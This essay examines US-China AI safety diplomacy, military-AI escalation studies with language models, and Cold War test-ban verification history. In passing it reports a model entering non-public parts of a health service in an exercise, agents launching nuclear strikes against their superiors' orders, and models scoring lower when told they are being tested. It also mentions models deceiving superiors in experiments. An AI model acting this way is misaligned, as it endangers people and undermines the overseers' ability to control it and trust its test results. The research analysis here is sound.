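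Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's own remark that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It mentions no agreement on military decisions. Xi's phrase is broad enough to include weapons, so the omission is not a denial, but an American negotiator could not use the Chinese account to hold China to Bessent's wording. The 2024 statement named one decision that had to stay with people. Xi's 2026 wording covers all AI, but it would be harder to apply because it names no decision.

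### Did the November exchange take place?

On 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments had still not announced a date for a separate session, EconoTimes reported. Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November, but by early December there appeared to be no public record of a separate session or any attendees. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange, or they may have met privately or missed their deadline.

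China's commerce ministry called the September talks in New York the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) lists He, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as participants. It mentions no defence official or technical expert, although some may have been in the delegations.

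American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The Chinese defence ministry's summary of the meeting, reported in Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026), does not mention AI. The two governments had agreed in September to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an autonomous Chinese boat hit an American destroyer, the accident would concern both the AI channel and the military one. Neither government has said publicly which it would use first.

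Having the Treasury in charge helps because Bessent and He already had a working relationship from the trade talks, and trade gives each of them something to offer. But it also means that disputes over tariffs and computer chips could disrupt cooperation on AI safety. The arrangement survived one such dispute in November, when the United States tightened China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the leaders met. A dispute over Taiwan would be harder to survive. Xi raised Taiwan at the same meeting, and disagreement over it had already ended the nuclear talks in 2024.

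### What the governments still have to draft

Bessent wants either government to be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes found no public statement of which incidents would qualify, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

EconoTimes reports that OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the service had belonged to the Chinese armed forces, Beijing would have found an American program in a military network and had to guess who sent it.

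The drafters would first have to decide whether such an event counts as an incident, since it involved no weapon and a private company was running the model. Researchers can list the ways in which AI systems act without orders, and officers can identify the ones that their own forces would mistake for an attack. Diplomats then have to turn the results into one definition in two languages and settle whether a government is responsible for its companies' actions.

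Deciding when to send an alert is a separate problem. If the threshold is too low, routine faults will bury the serious warnings, and if it is too high, nobody will send any. Whether the other side could detect the event and take it for an attack might be a better test than whether the event is "serious", which gives a duty officer little guidance. Christopher LaRoche made a similar point in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, arguing that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice. Officers can best judge what would put a rival's forces on alert, while researchers would have to say how reliably anyone can recognise an AI failure as it happens.

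Someone also has to send and receive the warnings. A Treasury official is unlikely to know right away whether a drone was following orders. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends adapting existing defence channels, including a telephone link, for military AI in the physical world. The proposed dialogue would also have subgroups with technical, industry and cybersecurity representatives. Officers would need to decide who on duty may send a warning without waiting for permission. In a case like OpenAI's, the company would probably know before its government did, so each country would also need to require companies to report quickly.

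When a military AI system does something nobody ordered, a state may be unable to explain it both swiftly and accurately. An officer might estimate that a rival commander would wait ten minutes before responding, while a researcher might need three weeks to find out why the model acted as it did. Diplomats could resolve this by requiring two messages, one sent at once to say that nobody ordered the action and another sent later to explain the cause.

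After the alert, the recipient might hold its forces back, ask questions or demand compensation. Godek and Elmgren include joint review after an incident in their dialogue, along with shared definitions, routine exchanges of information and notification procedures. Diplomats would probably need a clause saying that a warning is not an admission of guilt, because government lawyers might otherwise delay the warning. Officers can say what visible step, such as recalling a group of boats, would convince them that the other side had regained control. Researchers can work out which records would explain the failure without exposing how the weapon works.

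A first draft might require each government to notify the other within fifteen minutes of learning that an AI system under its jurisdiction had affected the other's forces or networks without orders. But a government could avoid "learning" of an accident by investigating slowly, and "without orders" assumes that someone can tell whether the system was following orders.

### The limits of diplomacy

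Diplomats work under instructions. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI, The Straits Times reported, and Kratsios ruled out anything resembling global control. An American diplomat who concluded that a neutral body should investigate AI accidents would be unlikely to get permission to propose one. But diplomats can ask for new instructions, and they would have a stronger case if officers and researchers described a specific danger.

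Diplomats also rely on ambiguity, which can make an agreement impossible to check. Each government can read its own policy into a vague phrase, and the promise of "human control" may have been acceptable in 2024 partly because nobody defined it. A warning channel needs more precision, since the person on duty may have only minutes to decide whether to send a message. But a precise text gives each government more to reject. Diplomats could put the broad promise in a public statement and the definitions in a technical annex, which officers and researchers could revise without reopening the promise.

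A government may also leave a call unanswered. The Pentagon said that China declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A government might stay silent to keep its rival worried, or because officials dare not speak before their leaders have decided what to say. Using the line regularly could make silence less likely. Godek and Elmgren conclude from earlier US-China contacts, including the military maritime talks, that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see value in them. Frequent test messages would at least show that the line works and that someone is there to answer.

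Even a prompt reply could be false, because a government that had ordered an attack might report a malfunction. The recipient would want evidence before standing down its forces. Diplomats can negotiate a promise to provide that evidence, but they need AI researchers to tell them what traces a real malfunction would leave.

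## What do AI researchers contribute?

AI researchers can find out how AI systems fail, tie a rule's wording to measurable behaviour, and design tests for the officials who buy military systems or negotiate limits on them. Much of their evidence about war comes from testing language models, the programs behind chatbots. Outsiders can test the commercial versions of these models, but not the versions that armed forces have adapted.

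### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put eight copies of one model in charge of eight invented countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could message the others and take up to three of 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran five models ten times in each of three situations, which began in peacetime, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. All five escalated at the start. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training did so in about 7%, and one of its outputs justified this with "We have it! Let's use it." In some runs escalation rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern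 that would have predicted it. They presented the work as a proof of concept.

*Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve newer models in 14,400 runs. In each run, a model acted as an agent that answered to a superior and chose from a list of actions in one of four high-pressure scenarios. Rates of catastrophic behaviour ranged from 13% to 99%, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to act in the war scenarios. Some agents launched nuclear strikes against their superior's orders, and stronger reasoning did not make the models safer. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out bad behaviour, so these rates don't measure how often it would happen in ordinary use.

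In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total.

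Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, were used in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a move with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, mostly by holding back, but won six of eight when there was one.

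No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, which Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The game's rules make this less puzzling, because territory went to whichever side had escalated further that turn, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Conceding would have moved a model towards defeat, so the result may show only that the models could work out how to win.

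In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI used written scenarios instead of a game. They asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. Military officers reviewed some of the scenarios and judged all of those valid. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of either conventional or nuclear force. The team varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of the escalation answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use, but under 2% recommended actual use. That combined share averaged 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, a gap that may partly reflect real differences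 in doctrine.

The answers also varied when questions were repeated. All five repeats gave the same answer for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some repeats and a non-nuclear one in others, so an officer who asked twice could have received very different advice.

The language a model reasons in can affect whether it chooses a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise the only nuclear-armed side in the last round of a contest. The models chose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 was a nuclear launch that guaranteed victory without retaliation. Touchent ran each combination of model, situation and language 30 times. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Five other models launched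 in most runs in every language. In another test, Touchent kept the question in English and told Claude which language to reason in. Claude launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese.

### What these simulations can and cannot show

The percentages measure different things. Rivera and colleagues counted actions, Jensen and colleagues counted answers, and Payne counted games in which an event happened at least once. Payne's games had about 31 decisions each, so if each decision independently had a 10% chance of nuclear use, about 96% of games would include it. Even a 2% chance would produce it in nearly half the games. The different ways of counting partly explain why Payne concludes that the taboo on nuclear weapons did not restrain the models, while Jensen and colleagues find their results consistent with it.

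A simulation can prove that a model is capable of a certain failure. It can also compare models under the same conditions and show which details, such as a deadline or the country they advise, change their behaviour. A commander cannot use it to determine how often a fielded system would fail, because that system has its own instructions, documents and tools, and a person reads its output. Jensen and colleagues say that any such system needs its own tests, because it may behave differently from the model inside it.

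The list of options can also distort the result. In the arms control scenarios, the models could only cooperate or refuse, and two of the eight refused about 70% of the time. When the researchers repeated a few of these questions with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. A diplomat would recognise that as a normal opening position. The researchers did not ask human experts the same questions, so nobody knows whether they would have been more cautious. Payne cites an earlier experiment on a US-China crisis in which models were more aggressive than national-security experts.

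A harder problem is that models may behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 current models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to start a war. The questions varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. Half of the 12,800 questions began with the added sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". That sentence cut the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score fell. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 when it was included, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support.

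Chupilkin does not call this deception, and few real tests would be so obvious. Still, an obvious test may make a model seem safer than it is, while a test presented as a game may make it seem more dangerous than it is. Touchent presented the nuclear decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly, but an army might get that same refusal.

Fujimoto and Benz infer too much from the experiments by Rivera, Xu and their colleagues. They conclude that if armies today deployed models like those tested, nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement. That would follow only if the models made the decisions and behaved in the field as they did in the experiments. Fujimoto and Benz also make a narrower, sounder claim that no existing method can verify that an advanced model will not escalate.

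### A definition based on behaviour

Language models are only one part of military AI. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler and colleagues look at weapons and command software that rely on machine learning, in which engineers train a program on examples instead of writing out every rule. They want special oversight for a class they call AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems, or AI-LAWS. A system belongs to it if it meets two criteria:

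- It cannot function without machine learning, and this brings risks such as misidentified targets, unpredictable escalation or worse performance in unfamiliar surroundings.
- Machine learning contributes to targeting or the use of force with some autonomy, even if it only advises and even if a person oversees it.

The definition excludes the Israeli Harpy, a 1980s drone that homes in on radar, because its simple tracking is predictable. It covers Russia's Lancet, a drone that reportedly uses AI to find its targets, and Maven, which the Pentagon's directive leaves out. This wider coverage is the definition's main advantage. The criterion about risks is harder to apply, because an official would have to know that a system poses these risks before deciding to examine it for them.

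Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect several kinds of failure. A targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. If engineers keep adjusting a system on European test ranges, it may perform worse in the tropics even though its training covered them. A system's performance may also drift after deployment without the operators noticing. A patrol robot on a tense border may misclassify warning shots as an attack and fire back. Commanders may follow faulty advice from an AI system because it sounds authoritative.

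They say that such problems are already visible in deployed systems, but their evidence is often indirect. For the forest and desert example, they cite a general article on AI errors and a study of how drivers understand a tampered stop sign. The example is plausible because this kind of weakness is well documented in civilian AI, but it doesn't show how often any actual weapon makes the mistake.

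They propose five rules:

1. States should ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight, and should ban or tightly restrict AI advice on nuclear strategy.
2. A voluntary consortium of states should write and regularly update standards for testing these weapons. Each government would test its own systems, without disclosing sensitive details.
3. States should ban "AI generals", meaning systems that give battlefield orders to human soldiers.
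4. International law should specify when civilian data centres, AI models and researchers become lawful military targets.
5. Universities and companies should declare how they will keep civilian AI research separate from military work.

Researchers' technical knowledge matters most to the proposal on testing. The two bans also depend on a judgement that the dangers outweigh any military benefit, which officers and governments are entitled to dispute. The ban on AI generals would need careful drafting, because a program that ranks targets for a commander gives no orders, but if the commander approves the whole list with one click and the software passes it to the crews, the result is little different from the program giving the orders itself.

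### Turning "human control" into measurements

Suppose a draft agreement says that "the system must remain under human control". Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that neither humanitarian campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" nor the Pentagon's "appropriate" human judgement comes with a way to measure it. They call for performance benchmarks, stress tests and monitoring after deployment, but give no figures. For software that recommends targets, researchers could replace the draft's sentence with three measurements.

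To measure decision time, testers first record how long trained operators need to check a recommendation against the original evidence. Then, in a realistic exercise, they measure how long operators have between the recommendation appearing and the last moment they can stop the attack. The result is the share of cases in which operators have enough time for the check. If a check takes four minutes and operators have that long in only 30% of cases, any approval in the other 70% is a guess about whether to trust the machine.

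Testers can measure how often operators accept wrong advice by planting known errors among an AI system's recommendations and counting how many the operators approve. They must also count the correct recommendations that operators reject, because otherwise someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Operators who expect planted errors will be unusually alert, so it is better to hide the errors in routine training. Shanahan's warning about connected AI systems suggests a harder test, in which the same error also appears in the intelligence summary that the operator would use to check the recommendation.

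To measure performance on unfamiliar data, testers compare the software's error rate in familiar conditions with its rate on terrain, weather and vehicles that the developer had not seen. They repeat the comparison after each significant update. The Pentagon's directive requires a new review after a substantial change, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that it does not define "substantial" for an AI model. A measured change in the error rate could serve as the definition.

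The last two measurements have to be combined:

wrong approvals = recommendations × software's error rate × operators' acceptance rate for wrong advice

Suppose, using invented figures, that the software makes 1,000 recommendations in familiar terrain and 5% are wrong. If operators accept 80% of the wrong ones, they approve 40 mistaken attacks. In unfamiliar terrain the error rate rises to 20%, and the same operators, still accepting 80% of the wrong recommendations, approve 160. To get back to 40, they would have to accept only 20% of them. A rule that limited only the acceptance rate would not detect this increase, and neither would a rule that tested the software without its users.

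The draft could then require that operators have time to check at least X% of recommendations and approve no more than Y% of the wrong ones, in exercises run at combat speed and in conditions new to the software. Officers would have to say whether the exercise resembled combat, and diplomats would have to get the other side to accept the same method. Researchers could supply almost everything else, but not the values of X and Y.

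### Tests for buyers and negotiators

According to *WARBENCH* (2026), tests of military language models mostly measure tactical success. The paper calls for tests of whether models stay within legal and ethical limits as well, because rewarding a model only for enemy casualties or captured territory could repeat the mistakes of past wars of attrition.

Procurement officials could write much of the researchers' advice into a contract. Jensen and colleagues recommend asking each question several times, shuffling the options, changing the country, and reporting refusals and failures. Chupilkin's results support including versions that do not look like tests, and Touchent's support testing in every language the users work in.

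The contract should also specify how many test runs are required. Claude made no launches in 30 Japanese runs, but at the usual 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true launch rate of almost 10%. A supplier would need about 300 runs without a launch to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. That is feasible for software that responds in seconds, but much harder for an exercise with human operators.

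Bessent expects a comparison of testing methods, which could begin with a model that anyone can buy. If the American and Chinese governments ran the same test on it and got different results, they would discover a disagreement about method before it affected a weapon. Inspectors would still have to check whether a rival's weapon contains the model that passed, because a shared test would not prove that.

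### The limits of technical advice

Researchers disagree about some questions that diplomats would ask them, such as who should test military AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would let each government test its own weapons, while Fujimoto and Benz consider checks by several parties essential for military systems. A government can accept self-testing more easily, but its rival has less reason to believe the results.

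AI researchers have different kinds of access. Academics can publish freely but often cannot see how a model was made. Payne, at King's College London, suspects that safety training explains GPT-5.2's restraint, but says that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it. The Simmons-Edler paper has five authors, one of whom works at the US Army War College, yet its list of military systems relies on public information.

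Researchers at the company that built a model can examine its training, but their employer may want to sell it to an army. Scale AI, which helped create the nuclear benchmark, also makes Defense Llama, a language model for military command and targeting. Defense Llama was not among the eight models in the benchmark. The team published the questions and answers, which lets others check the work, but only for the systems it included.

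Government laboratories may be better placed to test classified systems, though their staff might then be unable to publish their findings. Fujimoto and Benz work at such a laboratory, but their paper uses public research and does not reveal how any American military system performs. A joint body would probably need all three kinds of researcher and would have to record who had seen which system.

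Researchers may also expect too much of technical solutions. Fujimoto and Benz cite experiments in which models deceived their superiors, then suggest that advanced models could themselves join the international networks of experts that manage arms control. They offer this as a subject for research but do not explain why rival governments would trust a model in that role. Measurements may also become a less reliable guide to how a system behaves in combat once a contract depends on them, because suppliers then have a reason to train their systems to pass the test.

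Finally, researchers can estimate how often operators approve a wrong target, how uncertain that estimate is, and whether more time would reduce it. They have no mandate to decide what risk is acceptable, which is up to governments and the commanders who answer to them. Whether a 5% error rate is tolerable depends on what the attack is for, who might die by mistake, and how often people make the same error without the software. Jensen and colleagues respect that boundary when they report how rarely the models gave consistent answers and leave open what level of consistency would be acceptable.

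## When have scientists, officers and diplomats worked together before?

Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in 1958 to work out how to detect nuclear tests. They learned afterwards that once governments start bargaining, it is hard to keep measuring a risk separate from deciding whether to accept it. Later groups of experts worked on nuclear tests again, and on missiles and biological weapons, with very different results. All of these efforts depended on science, unlike the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which needed hardly any.

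### The Geneva experts of 1958

By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout had turned much of world opinion against nuclear tests. The United States wanted a monitoring system before signing a ban, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. In April 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that scientists study detection. He called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, Moscow took this to mean that a treaty would follow, but Washington meant that the scientists should find out whether a treaty was feasible.

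The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958 and lasted seven weeks. The physicist James Fisk led the American delegation, which had about a dozen scientific advisers but only three junior observers from the State Department. The geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which included a senior diplomat, Semyen Tsarapkin. The talks were political even though the US secretary of state had said that the scientists would need no political guidance, as Barth recounts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an insider's account that the CIA later released, the Soviet delegates spent two days pressing for a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded, then asked for a day's delay, apparently to get new instructions.

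Underground tests were the main technical problem. A deeply buried explosion releases no radioactive debris, so only seismic waves reveal it, and earthquakes produce those too. The experts planned to tell the two apart by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so every distant station should first record an upward movement. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so some stations should first record a downward movement. The experts had data from only one contained underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton (1,700 tons of TNT) American test called Rainier.

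The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. The Americans calculated that identifying nearly all events down to one kiloton would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British scientists, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships, which would identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100. The conference recommended a system of this kind.

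Evidence changed minds in Geneva to some extent. When the Soviet scientists overestimated how far away sound waves could reveal a test, three Western scientists analyzed more than 200 observations overnight, and the Soviet side accepted the Westerners' shorter ranges. The Soviet side took weeks to accept the use of aircraft to collect debris, because Moscow feared spying. Scoville thought the Soviet delegates were again waiting for instructions. They eventually agreed to flights by a country's own aircraft with foreign observers aboard.

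The experts left two political questions open: who would staff the posts and who could order an inspection. Even so, Burr and Montford judge in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003) that the report was positive enough to help bring the United States into a moratorium on testing. Treaty negotiations began on 31 October 1958.

### New data, two national readings

The United States had carried out more underground tests that month. In January 1959 its negotiators told the Soviet side that the new data had undermined the experts' findings. The proposed network would reliably identify only events of about 20 kilotons or more, not five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year, not 20 to 100, looked like five-kiloton explosions.

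American physicists also described how a country could cheat by setting off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, which might shrink the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban, and Albert Latter, who opposed one, presented this theory to the Soviet scientists. Bethe later said the Russians seemed stunned that anyone thought them capable of cheating on such a scale. One Soviet scientist replied that a cavity might even strengthen the signal.

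Scientists from the two countries met again in November and December 1959 and argued over the same measurements. The Soviet seismologists left out readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves. The Americans kept them. Each side then fitted its own formula for M, the seismic magnitude of an explosion of Y kilotons, as Barth describes:

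| | American scientists | Soviet scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | M = 3.65 + log Y | M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y |
| Magnitude of a one-kiloton test | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Earthquakes a year above that magnitude | 25,000 | 3,000 |

The two formulas agree at about 45 kilotons but differ for the small tests that a cheat would try to hide. The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000 such earthquakes. Fedorov defended the conference's report almost as if it were a legal text, and his colleagues rejected the new data partly because the American seismographs did not exactly match the instruments specified in the report.

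Every scientist's position matched his nationality, but Barth found no evidence in the records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments or that the Americans had orders to stress disagreement. The data were uncertain enough to support either side's interpretation, and each side chose the one that suited its government.

Both formulas were somewhat off. Later measurements at the Nevada site gave a one-kiloton test a magnitude of about 3.9, roughly halfway between the two formulas' estimates, although the magnitude scales may not match exactly. The Americans were much further off about how many earthquakes would be hard to tell from explosions. Romney had expected 100 to 500 a year in the Soviet Union and China, but Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s the true number was known to be about zero.

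The main reason was a better method of telling earthquakes from explosions. An earthquake produces fast waves that pass through the Earth's interior and slower waves that travel along the surface. Seismologists found that when the fast waves are equally strong, the surface waves are on average more than six times larger for earthquakes than for explosions. They discovered this too late to affect the negotiations. By the late 1960s they could monitor tests as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, and the network proposed in 1958 would have done about ten times better.

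### Three inspections or seven

The moratorium ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) attributes this to doubts about verification, pressure at home to resume tests, and each side's wish to win over world opinion. When talks restarted, the governments argued about how many times a year inspectors could visit sites of suspicious events in the Soviet Union.

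The Americans had started with a rule of one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists counted no more than 60 events a year, which meant 12 inspections, while American scientists counted up to 100, which meant 20. New research then lowered the count, and in 1962 American officials expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union above magnitude 4.75, the threshold they had earlier proposed for a ban. Under the same rule, that would justify two or three inspections, which is what Khrushchev was offering. But by then the Americans had dropped the threshold, and a ban that included smaller tests would have meant more unidentified events to check.

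By February 1963, the United States had reduced its demand to seven on-site inspections a year, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, and the Soviet Union still offered two or three. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that no seismologist had derived either number. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy's officials disagreed about the right number.

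The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had a practical argument for a higher number of inspections. He said that a government allowed only two or three a year could really use just one, because it would never dare to use its last. He wrote this in a letter, reproduced in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963), denying a Soviet claim that he had offered three inspections himself. In the conversation at issue, a Soviet minister had reminded him that he once spoke of a "small" number, and Dean had explained that he meant eight to ten.

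Better seismology could not have removed one of Khrushchev's reasons for resisting inspections. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that his country was "in a relatively weak position".

In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up on a full ban on nuclear tests and agreed to prohibit them in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Frank Press, the only seismologist in the American delegation in Moscow, tried to meet Soviet colleagues, but the Soviet side said they were all away or unavailable.

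Senior officers had the most influence at this late stage. Burr and Montford write that opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, would have doomed the treaty in the Senate. The Chiefs supported it on four conditions: an extensive programme of underground tests, well-equipped weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better monitoring. Kennedy accepted them, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

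### Pugwash and the black boxes

Some scientists had tried to break the deadlock unofficially. The Pugwash conferences, which began in Pugwash, Canada, in 1957, brought together scientists from East and West who spoke for themselves. At the tenth conference, in London in 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, later called "black boxes". A country could host them without having foreign staff there permanently.

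The Soviet government took up the idea within months, proposing three sites and offering to let international personnel help install the equipment. American and Soviet officials then exchanged data on background noise at possible locations. The United States thought seven stations might be enough, but the Soviet Union would accept only three. The Americans also refused to give up inspections.

Pugwash had brought a new proposal into the official talks with almost no political risk. But Dean told the Soviet side that he was highly sceptical of it because no trained American seismologist had attended the conference. An unofficial meeting can discuss ideas that officials cannot yet propose, but the right specialists must attend if officials are to trust the result.

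### The Group of Scientific Experts, 1976 to 1996

Scientists continued to meet occasionally in Geneva. After a meeting in 1973, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, two researchers at Sweden's defence research institute, concluded that occasional meetings would produce nothing concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a clear political mandate (Console, 2025, *The GSE Story*). Sweden proposed one, and the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976.

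The diplomats told the group to specify an international monitoring system, not to negotiate a treaty or decide whether one was desirable. For political reasons, they also limited it to seismology. Its members came from NATO countries, the Soviet bloc and non-aligned states such as India and Egypt. They met for four weeks a year, while hundreds of people in their home countries built stations and analysed data. Dahlman became chairman in 1983, and the group had only two chairmen in its 20 years.

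By 1978 it had a basic design of more than 50 stations, a system for exchanging data, and international centres to process them. It then tested the design in three worldwide trials, which Dahlman (2013) describes in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*:

- In 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries sent measurements to centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington.
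- In 1991, the group repeated the exercise on a similar scale, with a fourth centre in Canberra and digital data sent directly between computers.
- From 1995, 60 countries took part, with 43 primary stations and 90 auxiliary ones. A single centre near Washington processed the data until 2000.

The trials mostly used natural earthquakes, so states could practise together without revealing anything about their weapons. The trials also let the group replace its 1970s plan to send short bulletins by telex. By 1991 it could exchange whole recordings by satellite.

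Armed forces contributed mainly money and facilities. The Pentagon's research agency paid for a large group of seismometers in Norway, and Norway's defence research institute built it between 1968 and 1970, according to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. After the Cold War, researchers compared the seismometers' recordings with American and Soviet test records. The seismometers had registered every test, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO).

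Negotiations on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty ran from 1994 to 1996. The treaty's seismic network has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations, close to the design the group had tested. Other stations detect sound in the air and the oceans or sample the air for radioactive particles. The whole system has 337 facilities, and it detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

Dahlman attributes the group's success to its long mandate, its stable leadership and its formal link to the disarmament conference, which made states more willing to pay for stations. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) adds that the group separated its research from political negotiations, and so kept the idea of a test ban alive when few governments wanted one. Dahlman was judging his own work, but the treaty's network supports his assessment.

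Yet the group had a workable design for 16 years before negotiations began. Ringdal and colleagues, two of whom belonged to the group, say the negotiators took advantage of a "window of political opportunity". Although the scientists had made a ban verifiable, the treaty has never entered into force, because it requires ratification by 44 named countries and several, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

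### Measuring each other's explosions

While the group was testing its network, the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing about the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded that limit.

The accusation depended on how scientists converted seismic magnitude into yield. Rock in Nevada weakens seismic waves more than rock at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, so equal explosions produce different magnitudes. Richards and Zavales give later formulas for both places, which imply that a permitted 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan had a magnitude of about 6.1. Anyone who applied the Nevada formula to that magnitude would have calculated a yield of about 470 kilotons and concluded that the Soviet Union was cheating.

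In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to measure one nuclear explosion together at each country's test site. Soviet scientists came to Nevada for a test on 17 August, and Americans went to Kazakhstan for one on 14 September. Washington favoured a method in which technicians lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and how fast it shortened showed the size of the explosion. Both sides also made seismic measurements, which Moscow preferred.

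This Joint Verification Experiment came closer to collaboration between the three professions than the 1958 conference had. Diplomats negotiated the visits, weapons scientists installed the instruments, and the Soviet armed forces opened a secret test site that they ran. The chief American negotiator, Paul Robinson, was a physicist who had led weapons work at the Los Alamos laboratory. In 1990 the two governments signed a new verification protocol that allowed both methods, and the 1974 treaty entered into force.

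The experiment succeeded partly because its question was narrow. Both governments had already accepted the 150-kiloton limit and only needed a trusted way to measure yield. Each also hosted a test, so neither had to open its site without seeing the other's.

### The neutron detector

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 presented a similarly narrow problem. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25, and the Soviet Union kept both in closed launch canisters. The Americans worried that the Soviets might hide an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister.

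Fujimoto and Benz call the two missiles externally identical, but the treaty's wording is narrower. Article VI allows a party to produce a permitted missile with one stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned missile. The negotiators were therefore worried about a resemblance between parts of the missiles, though a closed canister made any difference hard to see.

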